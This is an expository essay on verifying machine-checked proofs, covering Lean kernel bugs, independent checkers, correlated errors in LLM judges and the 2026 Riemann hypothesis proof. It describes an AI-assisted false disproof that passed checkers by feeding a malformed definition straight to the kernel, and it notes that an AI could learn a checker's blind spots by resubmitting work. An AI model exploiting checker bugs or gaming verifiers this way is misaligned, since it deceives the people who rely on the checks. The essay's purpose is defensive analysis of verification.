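Rechecking finished proof terms takes far less work than compiling the source, because the tactics have already finished searching. Buzzard's comparison suggests that Mathlib takes roughly 20 minutes to compile on the 96-core machine. de Moura reports that one of Lean's newer kernels checks the exported library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. But he warns that the present export method does not scale to projects as large as the Fermat proof, and another project already exceeds 50 million lines.

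### The kernel bugs of 2026

People found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. That July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help, turned out to exploit one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to a complicated kind of definition in which the kernel discarded some information before checking it. Lean's rules were sound, but the code left out a check they required. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

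An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered this bug, because another part of Lean catches the bad definition before it reaches the kernel. The false proof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. A reader who looked only for strange mathematics could easily have missed this step.

Breitner recalls a short spike in discoveries of such bugs, including in other checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants. AI found seven kernel bugs in Rocq. These discoveries don't make earlier theorems false. After a repair, people can run old proofs through the corrected kernel, and only those that relied on the bug should fail. But the discoveries do show that years of use by honest mathematicians tested the kernels less thoroughly than many people had assumed, since an honest author has little reason to write the strange definitions that expose such bugs.

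### Checkers with their own proofs

Fixing known bugs does not show that none are left. Breitner, who works for the organization that develops Lean, wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt, in the summer of 2026, borrowed from the LCF design. Whenever the program took a step in checking a Lean proof, it also had to justify that step in a small system for set theory. It checked a sizable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

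Breitner then turned to a checker that needs only one proof, about the program as a whole. Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, in Lean and wrote the proof that it is consistent, under his close supervision. The proof uses Mario Carneiro's translation into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. A true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement becomes the empty set. Any proof that con-leche accepts must become a member of the set for the statement it proves. If con-leche accepted a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, that proof would become a member of the empty set, which has no members.

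The safety costs nothing in speed. When it checks Mathlib, con-leche carries out about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel.

Its guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory that the proof uses is consistent.
- The official kernel was right to accept the consistency proof.
- The formal statement of consistency means what its authors think it means.
- Lean's compiler, the supporting software that runs with con-leche, and the hardware all work correctly.

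A second checker, con-ron, reduces the risk from the compiler. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler bug that made con-leche accept a bad proof would probably not also occur in Rust's compiler. However, con-ron does not protect against a mistake in con-leche's consistency proof, because it uses the same algorithm. Anyone relying on con-ron also has to trust that Aeneas describes Rust correctly.

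### Does every checker need another checker?

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, although people had found soundness bugs in that kernel only months earlier. A skeptic could fairly ask what checks the official kernel, and what checks that checker.

No chain of checkers can end in complete certainty, but each checker can make a mistake much less likely. If con-leche has a bug that lets a false theorem through, the consistency proof must either rest on a bad assumption or contain an error that the official kernel missed. To miss that error, the official kernel must have a bug that affects this particular proof. People can also run the consistency proof through other kernels and study it for as long as they like. The confidence gained in this single proof carries over to every theorem that con-leche checks afterwards.

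This argument is weaker if the same AI system wrote both the checker and its proof, as Claude did. A system struggling to prove something false has a reason to search for a flaw in the kernel, so the two failures might not be independent. Breitner's supervision helps, and so would a consistency proof by other people.

The same objection applies to human referees. Nobody checked every judgment made by the twelve referees who examined the Kepler proof, and anyone who had done so would have needed checking too. Hardwig's chain of trust ended with a person who had the evidence, and a chain of checkers can end with people who have read a short list of logical rules and the statement of a consistency theorem, which is far less to read than 13 million lines.

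Carneiro's own checker, lean4lean, should add separate evidence. It closely follows the official kernel's code, and he has been working for several years on a proof that lean4lean is correct. In October 2026 de Moura expected that proof within a few months. `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which might otherwise lead to a wrong verdict.

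## How much a second, independent check adds

A second check, such as one of the extra kernels that `lake check --paranoid` runs, helps only with errors that the first check missed. Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 1 percent of the errors that got past the first, so 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. If the second instead misses a tenth of the errors that got past the first, 1 in 1,000 gets past both. If it misses all of them, 1 in 100 gets past both, so the second check adds nothing.

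Suppose a reader thinks a result is 90 percent likely to be correct, or odds of 9 to 1. If a check passes every correct result and 1 in 100 incorrect ones, passing it raises the odds to 900 to 1. Passing a second, independent check with the same error rates raises them to 90,000 to 1. If the second check instead passes a tenth of the incorrect results that the first one passed, the odds rise only to 9,000 to 1.

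Two checkers can miss the same errors even if they never copy or communicate, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 2 percent of errors are subtle. Each checker has a 50 percent chance of missing a subtle error and catches all the others, so each misses 1 percent of errors overall. Both miss a quarter of the subtle errors, which is 1 in 200 of all errors. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent.

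David Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the general case in 1985. If a checker has probability θ of missing a particular error, two such checkers both miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all errors gives

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If two checks missed errors independently, the chance that both miss an error would be the product of their separate miss rates. The actual chance is higher by a variance that measures how much errors differ in difficulty, unless all errors are equally hard to spot.

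### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s some engineers tried to make software reliable by having different people each write their own version of it. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. This works well unless both programs make the same mistake, because then their outputs agree.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults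 from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

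All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and 0 degrees if it is at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The students also gave very similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task had been hardest.

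Supporters of the technique, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed the result on careless development methods. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had reached the same conclusion. They also reported that voting helped, since a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority of three programs failed on 40. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one.

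In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a prediction of 115.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a circle just wide enough to reach the two outer points would cover all three. Using different programming languages gave little protection. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on some inputs, and in 81 of those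 pairs they failed on exactly the same ones.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average for individual programs would have been 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one program makes, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share.

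### Three searches for a projective plane

Agreement is even less informative when two searches both find nothing. A projective plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, and any two lines would share exactly one point and any two points would lie on exactly one line. In 1989 Clement Lam and two colleagues finished a huge computer search and found no such plane. D. J. Roy ran a separate search in 2011 and also found none. But a program with a bug that skips some possibilities will usually find nothing too, so the two searches could agree even if both were incomplete.

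In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) repeated the hardest part of the search with SAT solvers that produced certificates. The certificates filled about 110 tebibytes and took about 33,000 processor-hours to check.

Lam's search and the new one both tried to fill in a table with a row for each line and a column for each point. There are 66 essentially different ways to start the table, and mathematicians had already ruled out 21 of them. For each of the other 45, the programs listed every way to fill in the next block and then tried to complete each resulting partial table. Lam's team counted 639,624 partial tables, but Bright and colleagues found 639,075. The counts differed for eight of the 45 starts, and Roy's total matched neither.

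For seven of the eight starting points, Lam's count was too high. One count was 1,010 instead of 505, perhaps because the program counted every table twice, which would waste time but not miss anything. For the eighth, Lam's team counted 5,958 partial tables and Bright and colleagues counted 8,040. If the newer count is right, the 1989 search missed at least 2,082, any of which could have led to a plane. None did, so Lam's conclusion was correct anyway. Nobody can find out what went wrong, because the code and data from both earlier searches are no longer available.

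The final answer was the same all three times, and only the intermediate counts showed a problem. So anyone who repeats a large computation should compare as many intermediate results as possible.

Other parts of the proof have certificates too, including about a terabyte of them from *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020). But the proof as a whole is still not formal, because it relies on a 1974 result that reduces the problem to these searches. That result had no formal proof when Bright and colleagues published their study.

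### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, the separately written checker, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the official kernel.

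De Moura explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The official kernel discarded some expressions before checking them. The older version of nanoda did check these expressions, but not completely. An expression that extracts part of a larger object, such as the first entry of a pair, has to name the kind of object involved, and nanoda did not confirm that this name was correct. The false proof put an expression with the wrong name where the official kernel skipped it.

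nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find bugs like the one in the official kernel.

Multiplying the two checkers' miss rates gives the wrong answer for a proof like this one, because it assumes that errors occur without regard to the checkers. Someone trying to get past both checkers can keep searching until they find an error that both miss, even if such errors are extremely rare. A second checker still makes this harder, because the attacker needs a bug in each checker that the same proof can exploit.

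Some additional checks would not have helped. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, security researcher Brossard (2026) describes using the kernel bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's tool for replaying finished proofs also accepted the proof, because it uses the same kernel. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because he had copied that part of its design from the official kernel. Comparator alone did not protect users either. In its notes on the repaired version, Lean (2026) advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

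Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questioned whether separate checkers are useful at all in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers systems such as HOL Light, which have much smaller kernels.

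On 1 August de Moura reported evidence on the other side, though he did not mention Paulson. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes another case, in which the official kernel generated a faulty rule for proofs by induction. Checkers that derived the rule independently rejected the false proof.

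Paulson may still be right that no separate checker had exposed such an error in ordinary use, since in de Moura's cases people or AI systems were already looking for bugs. But someone deciding whether to accept a proof mainly needs the second checker to reject bad ones, and nanoda did that for every kernel bug in Selsam's set. People can also use a smaller kernel and a second checker together, so Paulson's preference for a smaller kernel is not a strong argument against adding a second checker when the proof comes from an untrusted AI system.

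### When AI systems check each other

Asking a second language model to check the first costs little money, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

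Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of such questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they pick among the wrong answers at random, they agree on a wrong answer about once in 300 questions. If instead each model has a 50 percent chance of being wrong whenever the other is, and they pick the same answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer in 3 percent of questions, or about once in 33.

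Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The vote may have done worse partly because it included weaker models. But on 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

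Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether similarity in how models write is a better guide. They took 38 models' responses to open-ended questions and compressed each pair's responses together, which saves more space when the responses share more patterns. They then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers and measured how often each pair shared wrong answers beyond what chance would explain. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 the maximum possible, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing models that write differently therefore seems to help, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

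Models also tend to rate their own work too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it, and all eight models had this bias. The bias shrank only slightly when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer.

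*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own outputs when given specific criteria, and that this bias was stronger when a judge identified an output as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that judges also favor models from their own family and models that behave like them.

But favoritism may not be the main cause. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too. On average, uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6 percent of the bias earlier methods had measured, though the models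 in this study were older than those Ansari and colleagues tested.

Both explanations are reasons to trust a model less as a checker, but they call for different solutions. If the problem is favoritism, a model from another family should do better. If the question is too hard, another model of similar ability may fail in the same way, and it would be better to run the code, repeat the calculation or ask a specialist.

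### How to tell whether two checks are independent

Having different authors helps, but Knight and Leveson's students show that it is not enough. It also matters whether both authors relied on the same textbook, software library or measuring instrument. Formal checks share at least the statement they are checking. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) got six Lean kernels to accept a misleading, easily proved version of Goldbach's conjecture.

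Where a checker's code came from matters more than its programming language. Translating a program into another language usually preserves the mistakes in its method, as lean4lean kept the official kernel's bug. Developers should be able to say which parts they wrote from a description of the rules and which they copied or translated from another checker. If an AI model wrote the code, they should also be able to say whether it could see the other checker's code while writing. A proof that a checker is correct can provide separate evidence even if some of its code is borrowed.

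Checking a result with a different method is often better than repeating the same method, because different methods have difficulty with different cases. Someone who doubts a formula for the area of a shape could estimate the area by scattering random points over a picture of it. Two people who derive the formula separately might make the same algebraic mistake, but that mistake would not affect the estimate.

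Training data is a likely source of shared errors in language models, but companies rarely publish enough about it for outsiders to compare what two models were trained on. A more practical test is to give both models questions from the same field with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. The questions should be about as hard as the real task, because two models that rarely share mistakes on easy questions may still share them on hard ones.

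The second checker should also reach its own answer before seeing the first. Someone who knows that a calculation is supposed to give 42 may stop looking for mistakes as soon as they get 42. An AI system that can submit its work to the second checker many times may learn which errors the checker misses, so it is safer to have at least one check that the system can't access until the work is final.

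When people use a checking process often, they can plant errors to measure directly how often two checkers miss the same ones. If the first checker misses 100 of 10,000 planted errors and the second misses 10 of those 100, together they miss 1 in 1,000. If the second checker normally misses 1 percent of errors and the checks were independent, it should miss only about one of those 100. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and measuring much lower rates takes far more planted errors. For software that lives depend on, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently.

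## How the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked in November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was a Lean archive of 175,187 files. It has 17,374,215 lines, according to an interactive map of the code, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge released no readable paper. He wrote that a prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

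Referees could not examine the proof in the usual way. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on Xena, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by answering them a day after the release. The questions were whether the formal statement matches the claim, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

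For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> and so on. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at every negative even number. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

Mathlib already contained this statement. Slightly rewritten, it is:

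```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 →
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

After the name, the lines mean:

- For every complex number s,
- if the zeta function is zero at s,
- and s is not −2, −4, −6 or a later negative even number,
- and s is not 1,
- then the real part of s is 1/2.

Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the formula uses k + 1 to start the list of excluded zeros at −2. Zeta is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires it to have a value there, and the condition `s ≠ 1` keeps that arbitrary value from affecting the theorem. The 1/2 in the formula means one half because `s.re` is a real number. Lean would round it down to 0 if it were dividing natural numbers.

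The statement is right only if `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib, long before Alpöge began work on his proof in October 2026. Loeffler and Stoll also proved familiar facts about the function, including that its value at 2 is π²/6 and Euler's formula, which writes zeta as a product over the primes and fixes its values wherever the real part of the input is greater than 1. Mathlib also has a proof that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function with those values has that property. A wrong definition would have made at least one of these theorems impossible to prove.

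Robin's inequality provides another test of Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. This is the claim that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. The inequality holds for all such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to obtain Robin's inequality in Lean. Mathlib's statement is therefore strong enough to imply the inequality, and a version that was accidentally too easy to prove probably would not be.

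The archive also contains proofs of four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge's code defines these four statements itself, so people had to read them separately. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) links to his explanation of why they express the intended claims. The name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often covers much wider families of functions, and the archive contains no proofs about those.

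### Does the code compile?

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules without errors on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also records that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This match protects against a forger who changes the definition of `riemannZeta` in a private copy of Mathlib and leaves the statement of the hypothesis looking the same.

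Michael Rubinstein compiled the archive separately at the University of Waterloo. When the Lean and Mathlib communities made their announcement on 21 November, they had heard from dozens of people who had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. People can compare copies of this 62-gigabyte file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes.

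Someone also compiled the archive in a sandbox without network access. Maier reports that this produced exactly the same export, so there was no sign that the code had tampered with the earlier build.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Volunteers stated the five theorems in a short challenge file using only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and a separately written comparison mode in con-leche (the checker with its own consistency proof), then compared the file with Alpöge's archive. Both confirmed that the archive proves the theorems as stated in the file.

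Sutherland also ran `#print axioms` on the five theorems. They depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no `sorry` remains in their proofs. He listed every axiom in the project, including those the theorems do not use, and found 15, all from Lean's core files.

### Is the proof valid?

By 22:05 UTC on 20 November, four programs had accepted the whole proof in Sutherland's tests:

| Checker | What it read | Finished (UTC) | Running time |
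|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which uses Lean's official kernel | Compiled modules | About 18:17 | Not listed |
| nanoda | Exported proof | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Exported proof | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | About 21:55 | Not listed |

Using several checkers was especially useful because, as Maier explains, some of the code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July had also skipped those checks.

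nanoda and con-leche read only the export, so it doesn't even matter whether the computer that produced it was secure. A file that contains a valid proof of the challenge statements is good evidence wherever it came from.

Two long runs were unfinished when Sutherland last updated this log. One was the official kernel's check of the export on a single processor thread, and the other was a complete Comparator run. The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier reports that neither run had produced a result by the morning of 22 November. The communities may have meant leanchecker's result, which came from the same kernel but used the compiled modules. Either way, the official kernel had accepted every module. A complete Comparator run had also passed for Robin's inequality, whose Lean proof relies on Alpöge's proof.

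The unfinished runs became much less important on 25 November, when Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It had about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator's strictest mode, `lake comparator --paranoid`, and after five hours all six of that mode's kernels had accepted it. His computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland used the sandbox and got the same result. Anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the shorter proof alone.

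### Results that looked like failures

Sutherland's log also records that the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof. They did not support one definition it uses, called a reflexive inductive type. One example of such a type is a tree in which each branching point can have infinitely many branches, one for every natural number. A checker rejects a proof when it finds an invalid step, and neither of these found one, so their results are not evidence against the proof.

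A newer version of con-leche supports such definitions and accepted the proof. Switching versions until one accepts would normally be suspicious, because the new version might be less strict, but here nanoda had already accepted the same export two hours earlier, and the newer con-leche also ran in its verified mode. Maier reports that con-ron had accepted the export by 22 November.

lean4lean accepted 175,182 modules with its normal settings but stopped on the other five when it reached its limit on the number of steps. Those modules contain proofs by calculation, which can take a checker a long time. For example, a proof that a number is prime might make the kernel test every possible divisor. Sutherland raised the limit and all five passed. A higher limit gives the checker more time but does not change its rules, so it can't turn an invalid proof into a valid one.

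The copy of lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36 could not read the core library of Lean 4.33, which the proof uses. This compatibility problem is not evidence for or against the proof. Anyone who publishes such a log should record "accepted", "rejected" and "could not check" separately. Counting every unsuccessful run as a rejection would have made this proof look doubtful, and leaving those runs out would have hidden that some checkers had not examined all of it.

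### How independent were the checks?

Claude was involved in almost every stage. It helped Alpöge find and write the proof, and it wrote con-leche and con-leche's consistency proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. Anthropic also stood to benefit from good news, because its shares had started trading the day before the announcement. Alpöge denied that this explained the timing.

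Using Claude Code to run the checks is the easiest of these to deal with, because Sutherland published the export and the commands. A skeptic can rent a machine and type the commands in by hand. Building con-leche takes about two minutes, and running it takes less than four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

con-leche's own origin is a more serious concern. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so their two verdicts are not fully independent, although a false proof could get past con-leche only if con-leche had a bug of its own.

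nanoda gives the best separate evidence. It is written in Rust, and Breitner names it among the checkers that people used for years before the AI-assisted search for kernel bugs in 2026. lean4lean is also older than con-leche, but Mario Carneiro modeled it closely on the official kernel, and the two have shared a bug before. con-ron is a translation of con-leche. Breitner's abandoned forerunner of con-leche started as a modified copy of nanoda, so con-leche may also owe some ideas to nanoda.

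Six kernels therefore provide less evidence than six unrelated ones would. A cautious reader might count three groups: the official kernel, its memory-checking version and lean4lean; nanoda; and con-leche and con-ron. Agreement among three groups is still strong evidence, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. The communities also mention third-party checkers written in other programming languages, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena.

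Checking the proof with more kernels adds no evidence that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because every kernel checks the same statement. Confidence in the statement depends on the people who read Mathlib's definitions and on theorems such as Loeffler and Stoll's.

### What the checks left unexplained

Most public reactions from mathematicians were more about understanding the proof than about whether it was correct. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately ...". Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for the complete Comparator run. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years. Others, including De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof"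 is an empty triumph*, deny that the archive is a proof at all. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said much the same a year earlier about a hypothetical Lean proof of the hypothesis, as Cutts (2026) notes in *AI is turning math into a science*.

Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Programs checked Alpöge's proof in a day, though nobody could explain it from beginning to end. Specialists could read Masullo's argument, but they had no program that could check all of it.

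People do know the outline of Alpöge's proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into three steps:

1. Results from number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, in ranges of numbers as far out as anyone likes.
2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would make those sums break the bound, so there are none.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second step rules out, so every remaining zero has real part exactly 1/2.

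Lean has separately checked that the hypothesis follows if the bound is true. The hard part is proving the bound, and that part has no readable explanation. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide to the proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a similar bound, then reduces that bound to 13 simpler claims, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code proves the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem first has to work out why the bound is true.

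The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prize, responded on 4 December. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It did not question the Lean check. It said that its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and that it still sees value in an unhurried evaluation. Alpöge plans to write up the proof properly, but the two-year waiting period can begin only after a paper is published.

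## Whether a verified proof that nobody understands is enough

When the Clay Mathematics Institute said that its prize rules concern understanding as well as correctness, it joined an argument that is almost fifty years old. The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). The paper attacked program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Supporters of verification hoped to make software as trustworthy as mathematics, but the paper argued that they had misunderstood why people trust mathematics.

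"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that a proof is a message from one mathematician to others. Readers look for mistakes in it, explain it to students, find shorter versions and use the theorem in their own work, where an error would probably cause trouble. People come to believe a theorem that survives all this. The paper predicted that nobody would do the same for a proof about a program, because it would be very long and very dull.

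This describes well how mathematicians came to trust most theorems, but the process can be slow and uneven. Readers took eleven years to find the flaw in Kempe's short proof, and group theorists relied on the Unbalanced Group Theorem for forty years without noticing the false step in its proof. That theorem was true, and repeated use tested the theorem much better than it tested the proof.

### Three charges against machine-checked proofs

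After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument, raising three objections. They say that the formal statement may be wrong (specification), that the checker is software that someone also has to check (regress), and that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct (utility). The first two concern whether the result is true, and the third concerns its value.

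A wrong definition can make a flawless proof worthless. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes this problem from inside a project that succeeded. The moonshine conjecture connects the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptional groups, with a function from number theory. The project linked the code for the classification of finite simple groups with a second large body of code. Guu argues that somebody has to check what the definitions mean, and check again after each update. If people skip this because everything compiles, they build new results on definitions that nobody has examined, which Guu calls "semantic debt".

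DeMillo and Lipton predict that the definitions for truly interesting theorems will never settle, so verification software will always report failure. But Lean has accepted statements of Fermat's Last Theorem, the classification of finite simple groups and the Riemann hypothesis, which contradicts their claim about definitions.

In their regress charge, they wrongly say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the language model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks the proof term regardless of what produced it. They also present OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts as a failure of the automated process, although Xena reports that none of them came with Lean code.

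DeMillo and Lipton have a stronger argument about compilers and kernels. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to programs, including new copies of itself, so that reading the source code would not expose it. Such an attack on the Riemann proof is very unlikely, because it would have had to get past checkers written in several programming languages. But DeMillo and Lipton are right to object to the Lean home page's promise of "absolute correctness".

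They also warn that one false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything. A false lemma in an ordinary paper has the same logical effect, but a human author who used it to prove that 0 = 1 would notice something was wrong. An AI system that earns a reward for every finished proof might use the lemma again and again, so the danger is greater in an AI-written library. Errors are easier to clean up there, though, because developers can recheck the whole library after fixing a kernel bug, while nobody can recheck forty years of papers that cite a faulty one.

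DeMillo and Lipton question the usefulness of a checked but unreadable proof, even if the statement and the software are both perfect. They say such a proof conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified. If a graduate student can't take a new idea from it, they consider its utility effectively zero.

Knowing only that a result is true can be very useful if other work depends on it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, the family that Alpöge's archive covers. Eric Bach later put a limit on how many quick checks the test needs, which is at most about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Someone who knows only that the hypothesis is true for this family can rely on the test without reading the proof.

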